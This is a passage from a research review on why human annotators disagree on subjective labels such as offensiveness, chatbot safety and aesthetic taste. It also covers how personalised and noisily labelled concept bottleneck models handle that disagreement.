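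Even the 33% needs some care, because it describes each person's average over five posts, and averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings. The questionnaire also overlaps with the posts. One post asserted that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and the scale for racist beliefs measures agreement with much the same idea. A strong correlation is unsurprising, since people who accept a claim tend not to find it offensive, but it does show that the ratings were not random.

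The second study was closer to ordinary dataset annotation, with 173 annotators rating 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. A single question replaced each attitude questionnaire. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and this time the result was clearly significant. But some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, so conservatives' dislike of vulgar language may explain part of the difference in offensiveness ratings.

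Annotators' own race mattered less than their attitudes. Black annotators gave anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave them 3.59. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would rate these posts higher than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. They also did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate those as more toxic.

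### A deployed detector

Sap and colleagues also compared different annotators' ratings of the 571 posts with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. On posts in African American English, its scores were closer to the ratings of women than of men, and closer to those of language purists and traditionalists than of other annotators.

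This could mean that the detector learned some annotators' standards better than others'. But the difference between the correlations, 0.29 and 0.17, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Both correlations are also low, so the detector did not closely match either group, and it scores toxicity, which is not the same as racism. Sap and colleagues describe the comparison as a pilot study.

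### Misogynistic posts

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) found that right-leaning workers labelled more tweets as hateful than left-leaning workers did, the opposite of the pattern for the anti-Black posts. The tweets had been sent to seven authors, journalists and activists. 109 crowd workers in the United States each labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, and then sorted another 15 into five kinds of misogynistic hate speech or "not hate speech". Right-leaning workers labelled 41.5% of the first set as hate speech, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers. On the second set, the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%.

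Right-leaning workers also agreed less often with the experts who had labelled the tweets, matching them on 62.6% of the first set, compared with 70.3% for left-leaning workers. Chance agreement explains a little under half of this gap. The experts had labelled only about 36% of these tweets hateful, so workers who labelled at random, but used the hateful label as often as each group did, would have matched the experts 52% of the time at the right-leaning group's rate and 56% at the left-leaning group's.

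The study also measured sexist attitudes. The share of tweets that a worker labelled as hate speech had a correlation of 0.48 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection, but only 0.13 with hostile sexism. Someone who thinks women need protection might well see more attacks on them. Gender had a less consistent effect. Women labelled more of the first set as hateful than men did (42.4% against 31.4%), but there was no significant difference on the second set, and men and women agreed with the experts about equally often.

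Interviews with nine other workers suggest that labels may understate differences in attitude. Most put the task's instructions ahead of their own opinions, because requesters can refuse to pay for work they dislike. One described applying a requester's rules to posts that the worker did not consider hate speech. Attitudes should therefore show up more clearly in labels when dataset builders ask for personal opinions, as Sap and colleagues did, than when they ask annotators to apply a rule.

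### Demographic averages

Few datasets record annotators' attitudes, so most of the evidence concerns demographic groups. All four datasets compared in *Who and What?* (2026) record gender and three record education, but only one records annotators' moral foundations.

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN, a dataset whose annotators matched the US population in sex, age and race. For one part of it, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. After adjusting for the comments and for other traits, they found that Black annotators' ratings were 0.29 points higher than white annotators', and that people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels.

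These gaps are modest on a five-point scale, and they are less certain than the paper's significance tests imply. Each annotator rated about 50 comments, but the statistical model had no term for the individual annotator, so it treated 50 ratings from one person much like one rating each from 50 people. A few unusual annotators could therefore make a small group look different.

The DICES dataset avoids the common problem of different people labelling different items. For the smaller of its two parts, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had 123 US raters judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless work. They recruited similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters. Latino raters agreed with one another most on a standard reliability score, but white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular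 answer. Both measures cover only agreement within a group, so neither shows whether groups disagree with each other.

Together, these studies support the claim that group averages differ, at least for some groups and some kinds of post. The differences are larger and more consistent for attitudes directly related to the content than for demographic traits.

### Moral profiles

Demographic traits may be a poor substitute for attitudes that nobody measured. In Lo and colleagues' study of canceling, the 57 annotators answered a 30-item questionnaire that scores how much a person cares about each of the five moral foundations. These scores had no significant correlation with gender, age or whether someone was a student, activist or researcher. Higashi reports a similar lack of connection between demographic traits and taste in pictures.

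With 57 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker links. Its own results may show one. When Lo and colleagues sorted the annotators into two clusters by moral profile, 11 of the 30 students but only 2 of the 17 activists fell into the cluster whose members cared more about loyalty, authority and purity.

Both clusters rated the comments as equally unacceptable on average (2.03 on the four-point scale) and differed only on particular controversies. For example, the cluster that cared less about loyalty, authority and purity judged that 71% of the comments about Andrew Tate, an influencer accused of sexual assault, defended him, compared with 61% for the other cluster. Lo and colleagues found significant differences in unacceptability ratings for four of the six celebrities, but their tests, like Pei and Jurgens's,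 did not account for each person giving many ratings.

### Predicting one person's label

If demographic traits shape labels, a model given those traits should predict an annotator's answers better. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. Their five datasets covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, and included parts of POPQUORN and DICES. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an annotator ID.

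For new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, demographic profiles improved the predictions somewhat, and annotator IDs improved them much more. Adding the profile to the ID barely improved them further. For annotators not seen in training, IDs could not help, and profiles barely improved the predictions over using the text alone. Profiles should have helped here if the model had learned how people with a given profile tend to answer.

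Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contrast by showing that a rare profile can identify an individual annotator. The categories that Pei and Jurgens used (ten age bands, four racial groups, three genders and three levels of education) allow 360 profiles for 262 annotators. A model can therefore learn how the only Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree rates comments, without learning anything about Asian women or graduates in general. Consistent with this explanation, profiles helped predict the ratings of annotators with a unique combination of traits, but did not consistently help for those with a common one.

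Their result is also relevant to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, which reaches the opposite conclusion. Its best model combined many traits, including political ideology, and predicted individual hate-speech labels with an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate head for each annotator. But the paper split its data by text, so mostly the same 2,300 or so annotators appeared in both the training and test sets, and the model could again have used detailed profiles to identify individuals. The model with separate heads was also a weak baseline, because many annotators had given only about 20 labels.

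The same problem affects *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). Its model passes each text to specialised subnetworks according to the annotator's demographic traits. The model predicted ratings better than the models it was compared with on a large toxicity dataset, and did well on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. It did not help on DICES, where demographic traits were only weakly related to the ratings. But the model also receives information about the individual annotator, and 40% to 92% of the annotators in the test data, depending on the dataset, had also appeared in the training data.

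Annotators' attitudes could still predict their labels. Orlikowski and colleagues used only four demographic traits, and they cite a study of sexism labels in which attitudes towards sexism mattered more than demographics. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that answers to survey questions about toxic comments improved predictions, while annotator IDs did not. There is only weak evidence that an annotator's demographic group helps to predict their label, at least when a model uses the group without regard to whom the post is about.

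### The annotator and the target

An annotator's identity may matter mainly for posts about that person's own group. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,000 annotations on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, three members of the group it was about (the in-group) and three non-members (the out-group) rated how toxic the post would be to that group. The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts.

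That percentage alone does not show that the groups differ, because the panels were small. If 75% of a single population would give the same answer about each post, two random panels of three people from that population would reach different majority votes on about 26% of posts.

The direction of the differences is better evidence. Out-group annotators gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group annotators to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Chance would not produce such consistent differences. A study that pooled all the posts could miss them, because a group that is stricter on one subject and more lenient on another may look average overall.

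Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group, so out-group annotators had to guess how other people would react. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong guesses rather than different standards. Such errors might explain why men rated posts about women as more toxic than women did, even though the women in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study labelled more of the first set of tweets as hateful than the men did.

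Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether context resolves the disagreement, by adding an earlier comment and a reply that a language model had written. In-group and out-group labels then differed less often for posts about Asian and Black people, but more often for posts about the other six groups. Missing context is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) built a model that includes the relationship between annotator and target. It learns one set of numbers for each annotator group and another for each target group, and adds both to its representation of the text. Each group also has its own output head, and the model adds the scores from the annotator group's and target group's heads. Because there are only four annotator groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white),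 the model cannot learn to recognise individuals, so it avoids the problem that Orlikowski and colleagues identified.

On a hate-speech dataset, the model predicted toxicity from the targeted group's viewpoint with a macro-F1 score of 0.65. A model that received the annotator's group as extra text scored 0.55, and one that received only the target scored 0.49. When the target had to be inferred, the scores fell to 0.59, 0.49 and 0.45, respectively. This is the best evidence that group membership can help to predict labels, provided the model also has information about whom the post targets. However, the models differed in design as well as inputs, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the annotator's group.

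Gupta and colleagues also compared two ways of training their model. It reached a macro-F1 score of 0.64 when trained on one combined label per group and 0.65 when trained on every individual label, so keeping the disagreements within each group made little difference. It helped slightly more on a version of the score that weights every prediction equally, which rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

### How much disagreement groups account for

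The claim that groups account for most disagreement has the least support. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels for sexism in tweets and found that the odds of a Black annotator calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white annotator. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of doing so, a Black annotator's chance would be about 85%. Even so, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels, leaving 8% for demographic traits and unexplained variation combined. A large gap between groups can therefore account for only a small share of the total variance. However, these figures do not measure how much of the disagreement is demographic, because most of the 92% reflects what annotators agree on.

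*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 study of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study of crowd workers from 50 countries in which ratings of hatefulness varied more between individuals than between countries.

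*Are we chasing ghosts?* examines how much polarisation anyone could attribute to groups, even with perfect knowledge of the annotators. It measures polarisation by how far a second peak stands out in a comment's ratings, from 0 for a single peak to 1 for two equal peaks with a gap between them. It then searches each comment's annotators for a group of at least three whose ratings have only one peak. If no such group exists, no division of the annotators, whether by gender, religion or an unrecorded trait, can fully explain the polarisation.

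In two datasets with about five or six annotators per comment, some comments had polarisation that no grouping of annotators could explain. No conversation in DICES, which has at least 70 annotators per conversation, had this kind of polarisation. Panel size probably explains much of the difference. If five annotators rate a comment 0, 0, 2, 2 and 4, every group of three still looks divided, even if each annotator belongs to a large group whose members agree. The paper also suggests that small panels may lack relevant groups, and estimates that about 20 annotators per item are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis.

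The paper tests recorded traits by comparing polarisation within a real group, such as women, with polarisation within random groups of the same size. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the real group is no different from a random one. Of the 21 statistically significant scores across four datasets, 17 were between −0.17 and 0.17. The largest, 0.53 for transgender annotators, came from only 31 data points. The signs are harder to interpret than the sizes, because a group more divided than chance gets a positive score under the paper's formula but a negative one according to its explanation.

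Race and gender were among the traits with significant scores, so groups do contribute to polarisation, but these results don't suggest that they account for most of it. Some of the rest reflects consistent differences between individuals. Annotator IDs improved Orlikowski and colleagues' predictions far more than demographic profiles did, and IDs could only have helped if annotators rated different texts fairly consistently. A developer who wants to represent those differences therefore needs labels from the individuals themselves, not just their demographic profiles.

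## Do people disagree about which concepts apply, or about how much they count?

An individual annotator can label only whether a joke is unacceptable, or also whether it is demeaning. The distinction matters for concept-based models because people can disagree about whether a concept applies or about how much it counts. Cleo may not find the joke demeaning, while Ana may find it demeaning but not mind.

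An ordinary concept bottleneck computes f(g(x)), where g predicts the concept scores and f is the label head. A version for annotator a is

output = f_a(c_a(x))

where c_a gives that person's concept scores and f_a is that person's label head. In the invented example below, each label head multiplies one concept score by a weight, subtracts 2 and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function.

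| | "Demeaning" score | Weight | Total | Probability of "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 1 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 4 | −1.2 | 0.23 |

Ana and Cleo reach the same verdict for different reasons, and an intervention would show this. If a colleague convinced both that the joke was thoroughly demeaning, their scores for that concept would rise to 1. Ana's probability would change only slightly, to 0.27, while Cleo's would jump to 0.88.

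Their verdicts alone may never reveal this, however many jokes they label. If Cleo's score is a quarter of Ana's for every joke, Cleo's larger weight cancels the difference exactly. The same can happen with several concepts. Suppose the label head adds up weighted concept scores, w · c, and one annotator's scores are a linear mixture A c(x) of the scores everyone else would give. Then

w · (A c(x)) = (Aᵀw) · c(x)

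The left side describes someone who perceives the concepts differently, and the right side describes someone who perceives them as others do but weights them differently. Both produce the same verdicts, so only that person's own concept labels can distinguish the two cases.

### What each kind of disagreement requires

| What people disagree about | Model | Labels needed from each annotator |
|---|---|---|
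| How much a concept counts | shared concepts, personal label heads: f_a(c(x)) | verdicts |
| Whether a concept applies | personal concepts, shared label head: f(c_a(x)) | concept labels |
| Both | f_a(c_a(x)) | verdicts and concept labels |
| Something the concepts leave out | an additional concept | labels for that concept |

Personal label heads are much easier to fit than personal concepts. With 20 concepts, a linear head needs only 21 parameters per person, and the developer can fit them to ordinary verdicts. Personal concepts could require each annotator to answer 20 questions about every joke. The choice also affects interventions. A moderator who corrects a joke's "demeaning" score changes the prediction for every annotator if the concepts are shared, but corrects only one annotator's reading of the joke if they are personal.

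Neither design helps when a concept is missing. If two jokes have the same score on every concept, but Ana consistently accepts one and rejects the other, no choice of weights can reproduce her verdicts.

### Personal rules for chatbot safety

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) wanted to recover the rules each annotator uses to decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, they built what is effectively a concept bottleneck, with shared concepts and a separate label head for each annotator.

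They had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in a dataset of chatbot conversations, then merged similar ones to get 483 concepts. A text-embedding model marked about ten concepts as present in each text. They tried two kinds of label head, a logistic regression whose weights cannot be negative and a list of rules that predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. Each rule names a combination of concepts.

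Oesterling and colleagues gave everyone the same concept scores because they wanted the concepts to record what a text contains, such as a mention of a weapon, and to leave interpretation to the label heads. This makes annotators easy to compare, but the method then attributes every disagreement to f_a. Some of the concepts they later used, such as "model: kind and empathetic", are open to dispute. If one rater found a reply kind and another found it patronising, the label heads would wrongly show the two raters giving kindness different weights.

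In tests on five language models acting as annotators, the logistic label heads matched 73% to 82% of the labels on new texts. The paper's abstract gives more than 80%, but only three of the five models reached that, and on only one of the two datasets. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The label heads recovered both exemptions, but the two simulated annotators differed only in their rules, so the test could not show what happens when annotators perceive a concept differently.

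Oesterling and colleagues then fitted rules for each of the 123 people who rated the 350 conversations in the smaller part of DICES, and compared these with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers treat the objections to users' words as a misreading of the task, and the other objections as a sign that the safety policy was unclear.

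The rules alone cannot establish these causes. A rater who thinks that a friendly answer to a hateful user is itself unsafe could also end up with a rule about the user's words. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. Their 123 raters include 19 whose work the makers of DICES removed as careless, so some of the individual rules may describe carelessness.

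Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. Millennials' rules, unlike those of older raters, flagged as unsafe a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had rated safe. The researchers suggest adding such rules to the majority's model. But because a rule can only label a conversation unsafe, the combined model could represent groups that are stricter than the majority but not more lenient ones.

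### Same direction or opposite directions

A label head without negative weights assumes that each concept pushes everyone's verdict the same way. Higashi tested this assumption on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Each face, picture or joke has a position on eight shared dimensions. A network summarises a person in four numbers, for which 10 to 20 judgments are usually enough, and a model uses those numbers to predict the person's other judgments. There are four models, each allowing more individual variation than the one before:

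- D0 uses the same weights for everyone.
- D1 multiplies each shared weight by a positive number, so people can differ in how much a dimension counts but not in which end they prefer.
- D2 lets the weights take any value, so a person can prefer the opposite end.
- D3 adds a personal adjustment for each item, to allow for tastes that the shared dimensions cannot describe.

Suppose the shared weight for figurative over abstract art is +0.5. D1 can raise it to 0.8 for Ben, who likes figurative art, but cannot lower it below 0 for Ana, who prefers abstract art. D2 can set her weight to −0.4.

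Higashi tested the models on people who were not in the training data. The table shows how much each step raised the correlation between predicted and actual judgments, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judgments | Gain from D0 to D1 | Further gain from D1 to D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (1,682 raters) | +0.039 (0.035 to 0.044) | +0.002 (−0.002 to 0.006) |
| Attractiveness of faces (2,501 raters) | +0.033 (0.030 to 0.035) | +0.001 (not significant) |
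| Artworks, from 20 ratings (553 raters) | +0.092 | +0.011 (0.007 to 0.015) |
| Artworks, from 100 ratings (551 raters) | +0.123 | +0.021 (0.018 to 0.024) |
| Photographs in EVA (175 raters) | +0.017 | +0.020 (0.013 to 0.028) |
| Photographs in AADB (55 raters) | +0.029 | +0.003 (−0.001 to 0.007) |
| Jokes (11,067 raters) | +0.039 to +0.056 | +0.004 to +0.007 |

For faces, reweighting was generally enough. D2 did slightly better on two other sets of face judgments, by 0.018 and 0.006, and Higashi cannot yet explain why. For artworks, D2 was consistently better. D3 did not improve predictions for new faces. Higashi did not try it on artworks, so people may still have tastes in art that no shared dimension captures.

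These comparisons can miss reversed preferences. D1 can imitate a reversal if it learns two copies of a dimension with opposite signs, and in the similarity tasks, reversing a dimension leaves the distances between faces unchanged. Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights directly from their ratings. In the two attractiveness datasets checked this way, 1.6% of the 2,501 raters in one and none of the 60 in the other had weights that, taken together, pointed away from the population's. For artworks, 9.6% of raters did.

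More raters differed from the population on a single axis. Raters of artworks varied most along an axis that ran almost exactly from figurative to abstract art, and 28% of them fell on the opposite side from the population. Raters' positions formed a single hump, so these 28% were not a separate group. The population's mild preference lay only 0.62 standard deviations from neutral. In a bell curve, that would put about 27% of people on the other side of neutral, close to the 28% Higashi found. A developer who split these raters into "abstract" and "figurative" types would be dividing a continuous range.

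The size of this minority depends on who does the rating. When 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, only 3.1% had weights that pointed away from the population's overall. The gain from D1 to D2 was 0.007, a third of its size in the original sample. Cutting the original sample to the same number of raters and ratings did not shrink its gains in this way. Raters who went against the majority on art were no more likely than others to do so on fashion or landscapes, so reversal was not a personality trait.

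Raters' four-number profiles described their tastes but revealed little about who they were. For artworks, the profiles explained 82% to 85% of the variation in preference for abstract art, but did not encode age, sex or interest in art. For faces, the profiles explained 71% of the variation in preference for male over female faces, but identified a rater's group, defined by sex and sexual orientation, only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

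Higashi's dimensions are not concepts that a moderator could use. The models learned them from the judgments or derived them from image features, and Higashi matched the description "abstract–figurative" to one axis afterwards. The comparison also cannot distinguish differences in weights from differences in perception, because by the equation above, D2 would fit both equally well. The study was exploratory, since Higashi formulated the four models after analysing the first dataset.

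### Named attributes and what they miss

Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, ran a similar test with concepts that people had named. They trained linear probes on vision-language models to predict eleven attributes of photographs, including lighting, colour harmony, symmetry and depth of field. They then fitted a personal linear head for each of 200 people per dataset, using 100 pictures that person had rated.

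For comparison, they fitted personal heads directly to the model's internal activations, which contain far more information than eleven attributes. They also fitted heads to average scores instead of personal ones. The table gives the average rank correlation with each person's own scores for Qwen3-VL 4B, one of the five models they tested.

| Label head | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores, all activations | 0.603 | 0.420 |
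| Personal scores, eleven attributes | 0.597 | 0.468 |
| Personal scores, all activations | 0.611 | 0.568 |

Ryu and Yanaka conclude that the eleven attributes are sufficient for personalising predictions about photographs. But the model trained on average scores ranked the photographs almost as well as either personal model, so there was little individual taste to explain. They then repeated the test on the 50 people whose scores for photographs agreed least with the average. For these people, a head using activations from another model, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.463 when trained on personal scores and 0.422 when trained on average scores. The eleven attributes reached 0.436, about a third of the way from 0.422 to 0.463. For artworks, the attributes also covered about a third of the gap.

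The shortfall suggests that some concepts are missing. Abstraction may be one of them, given Higashi's main axis for the same collection of artworks, because none of the eleven attributes covers whether a picture is abstract. Poor detectors are another possible cause. The probes were trained on photographs, and even on photographs they worked better for some attributes than others. For the Qwen model, the rank correlation between probe scores and annotators' ratings was 0.72 for whether a photograph emphasises an object, but only 0.27 for the rule of thirds, a guideline for composition.

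### Reading different values into the same post

None of these studies let the concept scores vary from person to person. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied that variation in *Whose Values?*, but didn't ask raters for an overall verdict. They asked 1,079 Americans to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly social media posts expressed 19 human values, such as caring, humility and achievement. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for others, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Another post described a newly drafted American football player thanking a former teacher. One rater saw gratitude towards people who had helped, and another saw a story about success.

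Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.201, even though all raters had completed training and passed a short test. This figure probably overstates the disagreement. Most values scored 0 for most posts. If two people each mark a single value but choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though both gave 0 to the other 17 values. Raters also saw the narrower values only after marking the broader category present, so one "no" could set a whole group of values to 0.

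To model individuals, Epstein and colleagues asked each person 25 further questions about posts and values that had divided people in a pilot study. A separate model for each value combined the answers with a fine-tuned GPT-4o's estimate of the consensus. These models are close to personal concept predictors. Their predictions correlated at 0.334 with individuals' ratings, compared with 0.294 for the consensus estimate alone and 0.260 for the average of the other raters. Most of their advantage over a random second person therefore came from predicting the consensus well, and a smaller part from personalisation.

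Even that smaller part may not generalise to new people. The test posts were new, but the people who rated them had also rated training posts. A set of twenty-five answers on a seven-point scale is nearly unique to each person, so the models could partly have identified individual raters from their answers, as Orlikowski and colleagues' models did from rare demographic profiles.

For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Whether people see a concept may therefore be linked to how much weight they give it. If people who care more about achievement also notice it more often, a model with shared concepts will combine both effects into one large weight.

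In Lo and colleagues' study of canceling, by contrast, annotators agreed more about whether a commenter was attacking a celebrity than about whether the comment was acceptable. A model with shared concepts and a separate label head for each annotator would suit that case reasonably well, but it would be a poor fit for "humility", because people already disagree about whether that concept applies.

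### Ratings of both the parts and the whole

To separate people's concept judgments from the weight they give each concept, researchers need concept ratings and overall ratings from the same people. *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) provides both in PARA, a collection of 31,220 photographs rated by 438 people, about 26 per photograph. Each person scored a photograph's composition, colour, light, content and depth of field, and gave it an overall aesthetic score. Researchers could estimate how much each attribute counts for each person, using either that person's attribute scores or everyone's average. If a person's own attribute scores predicted their overall scores much better than the averages did, personal concept judgments would matter.

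Yang and colleagues grouped annotators by their strongest trait on a ten-question personality test and reported how attributes related to overall scores for each group rather than each person. Among annotators whose strongest trait was extraversion, content scores had a correlation above 0.8 with overall scores, and Yang and colleagues concluded that these annotators care more about content.

The correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion. Scores for different attributes were themselves correlated at about 0.5, so some of content's apparent influence may come from light or colour. Pooling raters also inflates the correlation, because generous raters give high scores for everything. The influence may also run the other way, since someone who likes a photograph may rate its content more highly as a result.

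Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) collected the second set of artwork ratings that Higashi used. In *XPASS-Vis*, each of the 129 raters gave every item an overall score and rated nine emotional reactions to it, such as whether it made them sad, amused them or challenged them intellectually. They analysed only the overall scores, but the reactions could show whether Ana and Ben feel the same thing in front of an abstract painting and value it differently, or feel different things. The reactions describe the viewer's feelings, so a high score for "made me sad" does not mean that the viewer would call the painting sad.

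## What a single label per concept does to a bottleneck

Developers rarely have concept labels from each individual, so they usually train a bottleneck on one yes-or-no label per concept. The most detailed evidence of the effect comes from photographs of birds and other animals. People seldom hold conflicting values about wing colour, so this evidence bears only indirectly on concepts such as "insult" or "purity".

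### One answer for a whole species

CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is the standard test for concept bottlenecks. For each photograph, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes it showed and rated how certain each answer was. Koh and colleagues then gave every photograph of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote across that species' photographs. They kept only the 112 attributes that were common enough across species.

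A vote among annotators can remove mistakes and differences of opinion because it combines several people's answers about the same item. The CUB vote also removes real differences between items, because it combines answers about different ones. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, 35 of brown females and 25 of red males, and the workers label them all correctly. The vote makes the species "not red", so the 25 photographs of red males now have the wrong label. The equivalent for toxic comments would be to ask one annotator about each of a user's comments, then label them all insults because most were.

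Saralajew and colleagues audited CUB and found that the voted labels matched workers' labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only workers' most certain answers raised agreement to about 84%, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the mismatches. In nearly two-thirds of the mismatches, the worker had seen an attribute that the voted label marked as absent. In the rest, the voted label marked an attribute as present but the worker had not seen it, often because the bird's pose hid it.

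The researchers also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels alone. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, against 0.5% for random guessing, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than a ceiling, because the workers made mistakes and a yes-or-no answer loses detail that a network could pick up from the photograph. But the gap is wide enough to raise the question of where the bottleneck models' extra accuracy comes from.

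### High scores without the evidence

Each species has its own fixed list of 112 voted concept labels, so a network that identifies the species from any clue can predict the labels perfectly without detecting the concepts themselves. A model whose output exactly matched what the workers saw would agree with the voted labels only about 82% of the time. A standard bottleneck that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the voted labels agreed with them 94.8% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from clues to the species.

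To find out which clues a network used, researchers built a bottleneck that computes each concept score from one small patch of a bird photograph. They then checked whether the highest-scoring patch was near the relevant part of the bird.

| Part that the concept describes | Trained on voted labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
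| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

With voted labels, the network often used the head, which is a good clue to the species, to score concepts about the body, wings or tail. It did this less with labels for each photograph, but it still rarely located the tail.

Another test used a concept embedding model, a type of bottleneck that stores a list of numbers for each concept alongside its score. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores could not have told why the prediction changed.

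A high score for "curved beak" in such a model means roughly that the bird belongs to a species whose photographs mostly show curved beaks. That helps identify the bird, but a reader would take the score to describe the beak in the photograph. A toxicity model trained on panel votes could not rely on such a shortcut completely, since each comment has its own label, but it could still learn a partial one. If most comments that mention a certain celebrity were insults, the model could raise the insult score whenever the name appeared.

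### Flipping labels at random

The CUB audit used labels that were already imperfect. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately damaged labels in CUB and AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and measured the effect. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They also changed species labels at the same rate, but flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as changing both.

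The table gives their results for CUB when they trained the concept predictor and the label head separately. The last column shows how often the model named the right species after someone replaced all 112 predicted concepts with the correct values.

| Labels flipped | Concepts predicted correctly | Species predicted correctly | Species correct after replacing every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
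| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Park and colleagues also calculated a concept alignment score, which measures how closely the network's internal representations match the correct concepts. The score fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 58.4% with 40% of labels flipped. The share of concepts predicted correctly fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%, so concept accuracy alone would have made the damage look mild.

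With 40% noise, a bottleneck whose two parts were trained jointly still identified the right species 50.1% of the time, and its species accuracy held up far better than that of the separately trained model. But it predicted only 57.3% of the concepts correctly, which made its explanations close to worthless.

The harm was also uneven across concepts. Accuracy fell by more than the average for about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible. With 40% noise, the model's accuracy was only 39.6% on susceptible concepts, compared with 98.6% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the prediction, those with the largest weights in the label head, were all susceptible.

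Park and colleagues suggest that these concepts are more ambiguous. But the flips did not depend on ambiguity, and rarity may be a better explanation. If a concept is present in 5% of photographs and 40% of labels are flipped, 3% of photographs keep a correct "present" label and 38% gain a false one. Only about 7% of the "present" labels are then correct. Park and colleagues also note that flips make rare concepts look about as frequent as common ones.

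### Interventions and two remedies

The last column of the table shows that interventions can only partly repair the damage from noisy labels. With 40% noise, replacing every predicted concept with its correct value gave 53.1% accuracy, well below the clean model's accuracy without interventions. The label head had learned from the corrupted labels which concepts go with which species, so it often chose the wrong species even when given correct concepts. Models trained on noisy labels also lost more accuracy than the clean model when a person entered a few wrong concept values.

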